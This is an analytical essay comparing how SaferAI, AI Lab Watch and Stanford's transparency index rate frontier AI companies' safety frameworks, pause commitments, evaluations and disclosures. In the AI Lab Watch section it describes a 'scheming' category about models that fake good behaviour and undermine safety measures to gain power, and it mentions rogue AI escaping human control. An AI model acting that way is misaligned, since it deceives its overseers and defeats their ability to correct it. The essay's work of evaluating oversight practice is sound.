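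Companies can earn credit in two ways on a few criteria. For security measures, the scorers normally take a weighted average, with 60% for how precisely a company defines the measures and 40% for its proof that they suffice. If the company scores higher for having outsiders verify the measures, that score replaces the average.

One researcher assigned the initial scores for the first three dimensions, and another assigned those for governance. Two more then checked that the scores were consistent across companies. Rating twelve companies on 65 criteria produced 780 scores and more than 100,000 words of explanation.

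### One criterion, two companies

To earn full marks on pausing, a company must commit to halting development or deployment until the required safeguards are ready. It must also describe how it would pause before the risk became unacceptable, and how it would withdraw a model already in use.

Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP, from May 2025. In it, Anthropic firmly promised that if a model in training reached the abilities that call for ASL-3 security, it would pause training until that security was ready. Its promise about released models was less firm. Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could approve interim measures that the policy did not define. If those measures failed, Anthropic would withdraw the model. Stelling and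 colleagues gave it 50% because the policy left much to the two executives' discretion and set no explicit level of risk at which development had to stop.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 requires a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough, before any external or large internal deployment. An "appropriate governance function" has to find the case adequate. This implies that Google would have to delay deploying a model without an adequate case. But Google did not clearly commit to pausing development, and the scorers gave it 10% on this criterion. The 40-point difference here accounts for 1.3 of the 14 points that separate the two companies overall.

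OpenAI, Meta and xAI also received 50%, for very different promises. OpenAI would "halt further development" at its highest capability threshold but did not say whether it would withdraw a released model. Meta clearly promised to stop, but only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances. Given SaferAI's own rule about discretionary language, it is hard to see why xAI's sentence earned as much as Anthropic's promise to pause training.

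### Three rounds of results

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024, with Google DeepMind in second place. In the second round, in July 2025, Anthropic led with 35%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, Meta with 22%, Google DeepMind with 20% and xAI with 18%. OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored lower than in the first round. SaferAI rated no company's risk management better than "weak".

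The later paper extended the comparison to all twelve companies with published frameworks.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
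| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |

G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, came third with a framework that SaferAI had helped to write, as the paper discloses. This doesn't make the score wrong, but G42 likely knew what SaferAI looks for in a framework.

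Anthropic's overall score is about one point higher than OpenAI's, and that lead depends on governance. Governance adds 3.5 more points to Anthropic's overall score than to OpenAI's, and risk treatment adds a little under one more. The other two dimensions together add more than three points to OpenAI's score relative to Anthropic's.

Part of the governance advantage comes from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of Anthropic's ties to EA. SaferAI gives credit for an oversight body outside the board, and Anthropic's 75% on that criterion adds 1.9 points to its overall score, more than its lead over OpenAI. OpenAI makes up most of this difference through its board's safety committee, which scores 90%, compared with 25% for Anthropic's board arrangements. The scorers credited the trust because Anthropic consults it on policy changes and sends it reports on models, but these practices show little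 about the trust's actual power.

OpenAI scored higher than Anthropic on the danger that most concerns effective altruists, which is that a model will act against people's wishes. SaferAI uses the term "assurance processes" for measures meant to show that a model will not do this even if it can. OpenAI scored 30% on these, Google DeepMind 22% and Anthropic 14%, while the median was 6%. OpenAI had listed conditions that a safe model should meet, such as being unable to carry out tasks on its own. Anthropic had promised to develop an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risk, but did not explain how it would make one. All three scores are poor, but Anthropic trails both of its main rivals on the part of the rating where an EA-linked company might be expected to stand out.

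Reasonable graders could also differ by more than Anthropic's one-point lead. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between a score of 25% and one of 50% is not always sharp. Anthropic received 50% for its coverage of known risks, a criterion that makes up 5% of the total. A score of 25% there would have lowered its total by 1.25 points and moved it out of first place. The ratings support the claim that Anthropic and OpenAI have stronger written commitments than the other frontier developers, but they can't reliably rank the two against each other.

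### What a company could score by copying its peers

The paper also calculates a "peer ceiling" by taking the highest score that any of the twelve companies earned on each criterion and combining these scores using the usual weights. A company that adopted the leading practice for every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%.

Such a company would test its models as regularly as Anthropic, have a management risk committee like G42's and an advisory group like OpenAI's, and describe its security measures in as much detail as Amazon. Each of these commitments already appears in at least one company's written policy, which weakens any claim that they are impractical.

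The gap is widest in governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%. In risk analysis and evaluation, the ceiling is only 39% and the median is 17%. The researchers suggest that these gaps may have different causes. Other industries have used risk committees and internal audits for decades, so AI companies could adopt them now. But perhaps nobody yet knows how to set a defensible limit on the risk from an advanced model, in which case companies have no good practice to copy.

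The 54% ceiling shows what companies have been willing to write, but it is weaker evidence of what a frontier company could carry out. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Companies with less capable models may find it easy to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to act on them.

Even the composite company would have serious gaps, because none of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, and none scored above 10% on looking for unknown kinds of risk before release.

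### Why Anthropic's score fell after 2024

SaferAI lists several changes between the first RSP and version 2.2 that lowered Anthropic's score. The most striking was to the ASL-3 security standard, which, by SaferAI's account, originally required protection against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. Anthropic weakened the standard a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, a model that required ASL-3 protection, and version 2.2 excluded such insiders. SaferAI objected both to the change and to Anthropic's failure to justify it.

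Anthropic had also removed useful details from the first version. That version had a fuller procedure for responding to dangerous results, including a numerical safety margin, and it discussed planning for a pause in scaling. Version 2.2 would have scored higher if Anthropic had kept these details.

But SaferAI had changed its method as well. In 2024, it considered all of a company's public documents, including system cards and research papers. It later assessed only the frameworks, reasoning that a framework is a continuing commitment while a paper may describe something done once. Anthropic published research in 2022 on open-ended red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour without a fixed list of risks to check. SaferAI now gives no credit for this practice because it does not appear in the RSP.

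That change would tend to lower the scores of companies that publish a lot of research, and it may explain part of the fall at both Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The drop since 2024 is therefore not a reliable measure of how far Anthropic weakened its policy. The security change is better evidence because anyone can compare the two versions of the text.

### RSP version 3.0 and the promise to pause

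In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that SaferAI had scored. Version 3.0 removed the company's commitment to pause regardless of what its competitors did. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A footnote in version 2.2 of the policy already contained the beginnings of this position. Anthropic argued that if a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, its own contribution to the risk would be small, and it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation. Version 3.0 moved this reasoning from an exceptional case to the main commitment.

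Karnofsky published a long explanation of the new version. Stelling and colleagues cite it for the argument that rigid commitments can distort a company's assessment of risk. If a test result would force a company to stop work, its staff have a strong reason to conclude that the model has not crossed the threshold. A more flexible policy might let them report the danger honestly. Another argument for flexibility is that a company that stops while its rivals continue may lose influence without making the world any safer.

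The first argument is a good reason to separate the people who assess a model from those who gain by releasing it. It is a weaker reason to drop the promise, because a company that can choose its response to a dangerous result still has a commercial interest in choosing a milder one. The second argument may be right about a pause by one company, but it means outsiders can no longer predict what Anthropic will do from its test results alone. They also need to know how far ahead Anthropic is, and probably how it judges its own lead.

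In its paper, SaferAI praises Anthropic for explaining the change publicly, but Anthropic's 34% score is for version 2.2. The published weights allow a rough estimate of how much losing the pause commitment would lower that score. Anthropic's 50% on that criterion contributes 1.6 points to its total. If the new text scored zero there and the same everywhere else, Anthropic would fall to about 33%, level with OpenAI or just behind it. Other changes in the new text could also raise or lower the score.

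A loss of 1.6 points seems too small. The FLI reviewer who criticised the weaker promise treated the pause as something the other commitments depend on. If a company might continue without the required safeguards, its thresholds offer less protection, however precisely it defines them. A weighted average can't represent this because it adds the criteria separately, so a detailed security plan can make up for a missing promise to stop. Multiplying some of the scores, or capping the total for a framework without a firm pause commitment, would come closer to the reviewer's view.

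The episode also complicates the direct claim about EA, because Karnofsky's work on the RSP is among the best-documented cases of an EA figure shaping a company's safety policy, and it led to a weaker commitment by this criterion. Karnofsky may have been right that the new policy is more honest or more useful, but the change would count against Anthropic under SaferAI's method.

### Weaker promises at other companies

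Anthropic's rivals have loosened their frameworks too. Stelling and colleagues document these changes by comparing successive versions.

| Company | Earlier commitment | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A process for finding unknown types of catastrophic risk; safety drills | Both removed |
| OpenAI | No allowance for rivals' conduct | A clause making safeguards depend partly on what other companies do |
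| Google DeepMind | A fixed schedule for testing models | "Regular" testing |
| Google DeepMind | Three named governance bodies | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Google DeepMind | No allowance for rivals' conduct in judging a release | Risk judged partly against models already available |
| xAI | Outside testing of safeguards; immediate notice to law enforcement | No commitment to outside testing; "may notify" law enforcement |

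Google DeepMind had already made its safeguards depend on adoption by the industry as a whole. The "uniquely enable" test in Meta's framework also measures danger against what is already available. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that FLI's 2026 edition raised the same concern, that some newer policies make action depend on competitors' behaviour. Companies have also retreated from other promises. According to FLI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026.

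The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has defended flexible standards, arguing that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage. But flexible standards can fall across companies without any company breaking its policy. If one company releases a model with weak safeguards, a second can argue that its own release adds little risk, and that release makes the same argument easier for a third.

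Amodei's "race to the top" strategy requires a company to accept disadvantages before its competitors do. Clauses tied to competitors' conduct let the company avoid those disadvantages when rivals are careless, which is when its example would matter most. Amodei's emphasis on staying at the frontier may justify such clauses, but they make the strategy depend on conditions the company does not control.

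### GovAI's alternative

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, a 2024 paper by Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposed a different way to judge frameworks. The rubric has seven criteria, supported by 21 indicators, with grades from A to F.

Two criteria concern effectiveness: whether there is good reason to think the framework would keep risk acceptable if followed, and whether it would still work as circumstances changed. Three concern adherence, including whether the commitments are feasible and whether the people responsible have enough power and resources to carry them out. The last two cover transparency and outside scrutiny. The researchers suggested assigning grades through surveys, structured rounds of expert discussion or audits.

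GovAI's design addresses a weakness that SaferAI admits in its own. SaferAI checks whether a framework describes a process, so a company can score well even if the process is badly designed. For example, the company might define a clear threshold for dangerous abilities but set it so high that a harmful model stays below it. Under GovAI's rubric, graders would have to judge whether the threshold was good.

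SaferAI argues that broad qualities such as robustness don't specify which practices would satisfy them, so a company with a poor grade may not know what to change. SaferAI's staff attach specific suggestions to their own scores, and they expect frameworks that score well on their 65 criteria to do well on broader rubrics too. GovAI's paper cannot confirm this, because it proposes a rubric without applying it to any company. Grading the twelve frameworks both ways would be a useful test, particularly for Anthropic and OpenAI, whose totals are too close for SaferAI's method to separate.

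### Can a written promise measure safety?

The main objection to SaferAI's approach is that a company may ignore a good framework or follow good practices that it never wrote down. The paper acknowledges both possibilities.

xAI illustrates the first. SaferAI gave it 75% for promising to report publicly on its models' risks and 58% for safety culture, close to Anthropic's 63% and far above OpenAI's 20%. Part of the culture score came from a statement that xAI "seriously considers safety and security". Yet the company released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, despite having committed to share evaluation results. A draft of its framework had also included specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability, and the final version, published the following month, left them out.

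Google DeepMind may illustrate the second. Campos said it scored comparatively low despite doing some good safety research, because it makes few solid commitments in its policies. Google is one of the world's largest companies, so DeepMind's 12% for governance, below the scores of Naver and NVIDIA, more plausibly describes what Google has told the public about its risk management than how it manages risk.

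SaferAI replies that its criteria cover practices companies ought to document. Outsiders can't inspect a company's internal habits, but they can compare its conduct with a published promise. A detailed promise is partly meant to expose the company to criticism or legal liability. On this view, a low score means that a company has promised the public little it can be held to, whatever its staff do in private.

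This is a good defence of scoring the documents, though it narrows what the scores mean. They measure accountability on paper, and how well they measure safety depends on whether companies keep their promises and how easily they can withdraw them. When Anthropic lowered its ASL-3 security standard and later dropped its pause commitment, the public could see the changes but had no way to stop them. SaferAI's detailed records at least make it harder for a company to weaken a policy unnoticed.

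The paper contains at least one outdated judgement. Its company summary praises Google DeepMind for naming three governance bodies, but another part lowers Google's score because version 3.0 no longer names them. Such errors are easy to find because the reasoning is published.

### Laws that require frameworks

Governments have begun to make these voluntary documents a legal requirement. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use internally. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty from January 2027. In the European Union, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give the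 EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria.

Some of those criteria resemble SaferAI's, so companies that follow the law should receive more similar ratings from SaferAI. If the gap between Anthropic and its rivals narrows, regulation could be as much the cause as Anthropic's example. The laws could also discourage strong promises. If California fines companies for breaking their own commitments, the company with the most demanding framework takes the greatest legal risk, and cautious lawyers will prefer "may" to "will" in these documents.

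In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside the RSP. SaferAI continued to score the RSP because it was more comprehensive, so some of the promises behind Anthropic's 34% may not appear in the framework, which is the document regulators use to judge the company.

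## One analyst's checklist: AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman listed what he thought AI companies should do to prevent a catastrophe, then looked for public evidence that each company was doing it. SaferAI's staff, by contrast, score what a company has promised. Stein-Perlman published his results on the website AI Lab Watch, which he maintained from April 2024 to September 2025. Anthropic came first, with about a quarter of the available marks.

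*Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) describes the project as unfunded, unaffiliated with any organisation and "just me". Stein-Perlman chose the checklist items based on his worry that powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe. He first hoped to draw public attention to the companies' conduct. Some weeks before the launch, he decided he was not on track to do so, so he released a test version largely to learn from readers whether the project was worth continuing.

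### Objections to the first version

The longest reader criticism came from Dan Hendrycks, who posts as "Dan H" and directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit. He thought the scorecard was "a little too quirky and not ecumenical enough" to put social pressure on companies.

Much of Hendrycks's complaint was that Stein-Perlman had built one community's worries into the criteria. The site's stated scope was extreme risks in general, but Hendrycks thought it focused mostly on rogue AI (systems that escape human control) and gave too little priority to biological threats. In the training category, a company earned twice as many points for having someone work on scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI on tasks that people can't easily check) as for red-teaming. Hendrycks called this "an EA vibes check". He added that two other categories rewarded much the same work, so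 companies in effect got credit for it three times.

Hendrycks also disputed the site's claim that companies outside the leading few published almost no alignment research. Meta had published dozens of papers that it called alignment. Hendrycks regarded them as general work on making models more capable, but he saw little difference between them and papers in the style of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles. A rater therefore needs to explain what counts as alignment research. Hendrycks said the test can't be whether EA authors wrote the paper, and probably shouldn't be whether "alignment" appears in the title.

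This is a serious problem for anyone using such a scorecard to judge effective altruism. If a rater recognises good research partly by the circle it comes from, an EA-linked developer's ties will raise its score, whatever it does about safety.

Hendrycks also pointed out that companies earned governance credit for an unusual legal form, but none for having a chief risk officer or an internal audit committee. He thought the security scores looked backwards, because large technology companies have protected valuable systems for far longer than Anthropic or OpenAI. Stein-Perlman also had the impression that Google's security was better than theirs, but said he couldn't find objective criteria, using public information, that would capture the difference.

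Stein-Perlman thanked Hendrycks for the criticism but disputed some of the facts. Another reader noticed that a company could satisfy the first deployment criterion by assessing the risks of releasing a model's weights, then lose marks on the remaining criteria for releasing them. Stein-Perlman agreed that this part of the scorecard was flawed.

A commenter worried about the same bias made a good argument for the project. The commenter wrote that people who fear AI are often accused of favouring Anthropic because their friends work there, and thought the accusation had some merit, since many of these people could not say in any detail how Anthropic differed from OpenAI. A public list of what each company does would at least let them check.

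### The rebuilt scorecard

In May 2025 Stein-Perlman replaced the first version with one he had written from scratch. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) called the new content more current and of higher quality. Because he changed the criteria, readers can't compare a company's scores in the two versions to see whether it improved.

The new version had seven categories.

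| Category | Weight | What Stein-Perlman thought a company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | Test whether its models have dangerous abilities or are close to having them, and prepare to check how they would behave when the stakes are high |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | Prepare for models that fake good behaviour and undermine safety measures to gain power, especially models in use inside the company |
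| Boosting safety research | 14% | Do and publish research on extreme risks, and help outside researchers with mentoring and deep access to models |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | Prepare to stop customers from using a model to cause a catastrophe |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | Prepare to protect model weights and code even against a top-priority operation by the most capable hackers in the world |
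| Risk information sharing | 8% | Tell others about incidents, risks and abilities, while keeping some research on capabilities private |
| Planning | 6% | Plan for dangerous abilities arriving soon and for safety turning out to be hard |

The change answered part of Hendrycks's criticism. Internal governance no longer had its own category, and readers could see from the word "scheming" how much weight the checklist gave to the fear of rogue AI. Meta now received some credit for research, but Stein-Perlman still had to decide which research counted as focused on extreme risks.

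On 13 July 2025, AI Lab Watch showed these scores:

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Scheming | Research | Misuse | Extreme security | Information sharing | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 27% | 44% | 3% | 68% | 12% | 3% | 35% | 14% |
| Google DeepMind | 21% | 29% | 8% | 56% | 4% | 5% | 13% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 17% | 32% | 2% | 37% | 5% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| Meta | 5% | 1% | 2% | 28% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
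| xAI | 3% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 28% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 3% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| DeepSeek | 1% | 0% | 2% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic led in four categories and Google DeepMind in the other three: scheming, extreme security and planning. Those three are about as close as the scorecard comes to the fear that drew effective altruists to AI, yet Google DeepMind has only weak EA ties. Its leads in scheming and extreme security are tiny, though, and one generous reading of a single document could probably produce a difference of 5% against 3%. Its lead in planning, 26% against Anthropic's 14%, is harder to attribute to chance.

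Stein-Perlman made small changes to the scores over the summer. He raised Anthropic's score for research to 70% and its score for misuse prevention to 14%, cut Google DeepMind's research score to 52%, and gave Meta and xAI 6% each for risk assessment. If the weights and the scores for information sharing and planning stayed as they were in July, the three leaders' final overall scores were about 28%, 20% and 18%.

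In a notice on the site, Stein-Perlman wrote that as of September 2025 he was no longer maintaining it, and that he might return or hand it to someone else. He gave no reason in the notice. In 2024 he had looked for an institution to host the project, and by 2026 he had moved to a different kind of work. He described his job as prioritisation research for longtermist philanthropy, and said on the EA Forum that he was researching donation opportunities. The scores are therefore more than a year old, and predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP and everything else the companies have done in 2026.

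### What 27% means

Stein-Perlman's total is a weighted average, like SaferAI's. Anthropic scored 44% on risk assessment, which has a weight of 27%, so the category contributed 11.9 points (0.44 × 27), more than two-fifths of its overall score. Google DeepMind scored 29%, which contributed 7.8 points. The 4.1-point difference accounts for well over half of Anthropic's 6.4-point lead before rounding.

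A perfect score would mean that a company was doing everything on Stein-Perlman's list to his satisfaction, but its models could still be unsafe. Anthropic's 27% does not measure how safe its models were or how much risk it had removed, and the scores do not show that Anthropic was nine times as careful as xAI.

The totals are low largely because no company earned much in three heavily weighted categories. Scheming, misuse and extreme security account for 45 of the 100 points, and Anthropic earned only 2.4 of those 45. A company with Anthropic's scores in these three categories and full points in everything else would score 57%.

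All three categories concern preparation for models more dangerous than those of mid-2025. Stein-Perlman wanted protection against misuse to be ready "once models are capable of enabling catastrophic harm", and strong security by the time AI greatly speeds up research. A low score is therefore partly a judgement that a company was late in preparing. Someone who expected such models to take longer to arrive could accept all of his facts and be less alarmed by a low score.

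A zero can also mean that a company said nothing he could credit. OpenAI got 0% for planning, but it is hard to believe that nobody there had planned for dangerous abilities. One person working from public information cannot avoid this disclosure bias. Oddly, xAI scored more than twice as high as Google DeepMind for sharing information about risks, and that category supplied about three-quarters of xAI's overall score of 3%.

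Stein-Perlman weighted each category by both its importance for safety and how much his criteria could reveal about it. Planning may therefore count for only 6% because outsiders can learn so little about a company's plans, not because he thought plans were unimportant. As a result, the total score doesn't show which company does best on the things that matter most.

Still, Anthropic's first place does not depend on his exact weights. If all seven categories counted equally, the top three companies would stay in the same order, with scores of 26%, 20% and 15%. Google DeepMind would overtake Anthropic only if the three categories in which Google DeepMind leads made up about 73% of the total weight, up from 39%. Someone who cared almost exclusively about scheming, state-backed theft and planning could defend such weights, but most readers would not choose them. The ranking is more vulnerable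 to errors in the scores within each category, because changing the weights does not correct a wrong judgement about how well a company assesses its risks.

### The dispute over the percentages

When Stein-Perlman announced the rebuilt scorecard, he said he didn't "feel great" about its numbers and saw the site mainly as a collection of information. On the site, he wrote that he endorsed the words more than the numbers, and that the scores and weights were "largely judgment calls".

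Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why, in that case, the website had so many numbers. He thought the presentation drew much more attention to the scores than to the information. Stein-Perlman replied that the numbers were "much better than any substitute that currently exists". He said they conveyed a lot of real information that a more cautious design would lose, and he knew of no good way to make them less prominent without losing their value.

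Another commenter, Anders Lindström, liked the breakdown of each company's position but thought it silly to put a score on guesswork. Many readers disagreed. He then asked them what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% meant, and said he really wanted to know, but nobody answered.

The best defence of the scores came from Oliver Habryka, who had helped to design the site. He argued that readers could use them to navigate a large amount of text. The table shows where companies differ most or where a score is unusually high or low, and readers can click any cell for the details.

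The percentages work well as long as readers click through to the text behind them. The 68% for research can lead a reader to look at what Anthropic publishes, and FLI later drew on Stein-Perlman's tracker of that research for its own index. But people can easily quote a total of 27% without the text, and then Lindström's question has no good answer. SaferAI at least published a scale that defines what 25% or 50% should mean for each criterion. Stein-Perlman's percentages are best read as one informed person's opinion about which companies are ahead and in which areas.

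Stein-Perlman also had doubts about Anthropic. In May 2024 he published a post titled "Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless". The following month he examined the company's certificate of incorporation, but it left most of his questions about the trust unanswered.

### The lobbying record he did not score

Hendrycks had also suggested giving companies points for how they act towards legislation. His centre co-sponsored SB 1047, a California frontier AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and had found some companies much more hostile than others. Stein-Perlman tracked this on a separate page that did not affect the scores.

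His last summary, *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), suggests that scoring policy advocacy as a category would have helped Anthropic. Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic first asked for amendments and was neutral on the final version. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft lobbied against the part of the EU's AI Act that concerned them most, and Anthropic did not. Anthropic also opposed preemption, in which a federal law would override state AI laws, while Meta, OpenAI and Google supported it.

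Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic was better than its rivals on regulation, but that every American frontier developer opposed strong rules to some degree. He wrote that Anthropic "basically opposes regulation that goes beyond transparency", and that Jack Clark, who leads its policy work, mostly calls regulation premature or says it should not be burdensome. Clark had criticised New York's RAISE Act. Stein-Perlman also thought Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 was less supportive than many people believed.

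### Checking the companies' own tests

Risk assessment had the largest weight in the scorecard, and on the same day in May 2025 Stein-Perlman launched a second site to examine it more closely. On AI Safety Claims Analysis, at AISafetyClaims.org, he examines whether the results companies report from their tests for dangerous abilities support the conclusion that a model is safe enough. In *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, he listed problems from each company's recent reports. He described these problems as "cherry-picked bad stuff", so the list is not a balanced assessment.

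Many of the faults concern elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. Testers may let the model reason step by step, give it software tools, or allow it several attempts. Poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless.

Meta was the clearest case. Its researchers tested their models on hacking tasks, got low scores and concluded that such models were unlikely to disrupt computer security. Other researchers reran the tests but let the model reason in steps and use tools, and the score on one test rose from 5% to 100%. In the next version of its tests, Meta acknowledged the missing techniques as a limitation but kept the same method.

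Anthropic had a similar problem, though the evidence is less conclusive. It claimed to have shown that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not do software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Part of the evidence was a selection of tasks from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems on which 100% very roughly matches a human expert. In Anthropic's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 24% and its predecessor scored 21%. METR had earlier obtained 51% from the predecessor, 30 points more than Anthropic did and ten times the difference between the two models in Anthropic's tests.

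Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because of differences in its internal systems. Stein-Perlman found this evasive and thought that if elicitation explained most of the gap in scores, Anthropic's results were close to meaningless. He admitted that METR's way of reporting results was complicated and that he had not looked into it.

He also objected that Anthropic gave the model only one attempt at each problem in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. Anthropic had earlier planned to allow ten attempts on tests of this kind and count a single success as a pass, because a model that succeeds a tenth of the time can probably be improved easily. A model with a 10% chance on each independent attempt passes 10% of the time with one attempt and about 65% of the time with ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Stein-Perlman noted that a reasonable person at Anthropic disagreed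 with him.

OpenAI said that its models did not meaningfully help novices create biological threats, but it did not explain how its test results supported that conclusion. Its o3 model did so well on the first of four biology tests that OpenAI said the test was nearing its limit, and it matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI also did not say what result would have changed its conclusion.

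Stein-Perlman thought Google DeepMind's hacking tests seemed good, but the company revealed little about elicitation. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved four of the twelve hardest challenges, apparently enough to set off an internal early warning. Google did not say how many the model would have to solve to count as dangerous. xAI had done no tests for dangerous abilities.

These findings make Anthropic's 44% for risk assessment look less impressive. It was the best score of any company and contributed more than any other category to Anthropic's total, but Stein-Perlman, who gave the score, thought that some of the tests behind it could not support Anthropic's conclusions. His *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, from June 2025, makes the case more generally, covering Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He added that nobody outside the companies could hold them to good testing,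 and that outside testers sometimes found stronger abilities than the companies did. He wanted companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, which he thought should be easy, though better elicitation and real accountability would be harder.

The companies soon changed their position on biology. By the time Stein-Perlman wrote *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, later in 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their strongest models might give extremists substantial help with biological weapons. The newer models were more capable, so this doesn't prove that the earlier assurances were false, but OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of such abilities while still giving those assurances. From then on, the companies argued that their models were safe because their filters block dangerous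 answers and their security keeps extremists from stealing the weights. Stein-Perlman questioned both claims too, and stopped updating his scorecard soon afterwards.

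## Disclosure counts and audits of kept promises

The FLI panel, SaferAI and Stein-Perlman chose their criteria largely because they worry about catastrophe. University researchers have rated many of the same companies on broader questions, such as how much they tell the public about their models and whether they kept promises to a government. If Anthropic does well only with raters who share its concern about extreme risk, its lead should disappear in these ratings. Its lead shrinks, and it disappears in two cases. Anthropic scored below OpenAI, Google and Meta in the first edition of Stanford's transparency index, and just below OpenAI in an audit of promises to the White House.

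### One hundred yes-or-no items

Rishi Bommasani, Kevin Klyman and colleagues launched the Stanford index with *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* in October 2023. Foundation models are the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A company earns one point for each of 100 items on which it discloses enough, with no partial credit.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, came out in December 2025 and divides its items into three groups. The 34 "upstream" items cover what goes into a model, including training data, the people who label it, computing power, energy, water and money. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its size, abilities, risks and safeguards. The last 36, called "downstream", cover who uses the model, what the company forbids and how it handles misuse.

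Each item has a written standard. For example, to earn the point for data size, a company must give the amount of training data to at least one significant figure, with separate amounts for text, images and other types. Two researchers score every item independently. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion.

Each company then receives its draft scores and can respond. In 2025 the average company clarified or corrected its disclosures on about 19 items and gained nearly 10 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points. A company's total therefore depends partly on how much effort it puts into its response.

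Seven of the 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, wrote the first draft of their own reports. Anthropic did not, so the researchers compiled one from public documents, with help from a search agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude model. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high on average, partly because they could disclose new information while writing. Anthropic responded at length to its draft scores, but its total may still be slightly too low relative to those of its three main rivals.

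### Anthropic's rise from fourth to first among four

The ranks in brackets compare only these four companies.

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 (4th) | 51 (2nd) | 46 (1st) |
| Google | 40 (3rd) | 47 (4th) | 41 (2nd) |
| OpenAI | 48 (2nd) | 49 (3rd) | 35 (3rd) |
| Meta | 54 (1st) | 60 (1st) | 31 (4th) |
| Average of all companies | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Companies rated | 10 | 14 | 13 |

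Anthropic has never led the whole field. At least five companies scored higher in each of the first two editions. In 2025 it came fourth of 13, with Google fifth, OpenAI seventh and Meta ninth. (One passage of the 2025 paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28 and puts Meta eighth, but the rest of the paper supports the figures above.)

The top three in 2025 were IBM with 95 points, Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. All three sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that such customers want to know what they are building on, which gives the seller a reason to disclose. Amazon also sells mainly to businesses and scored only 39, so the business model can't be the whole explanation. Still, the top three scores suggest that a company can have strong reasons to be open that are unrelated to effective altruism or a fear of catastrophe.

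Anthropic reached first place among the four even though its score fell five points between 2024 and 2025. OpenAI lost 14 points and Meta lost 29. Some of these losses reflect a harder test. The researchers made several items stricter, and only nine of the 100 stayed the same, while 55 were new.

Other losses came from companies disclosing less than they had before. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power in 2024 but named no source in 2025. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but none for Llama 4. Anthropic's rank improved in good part because its rivals now disclose less.

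### What Anthropic keeps secret

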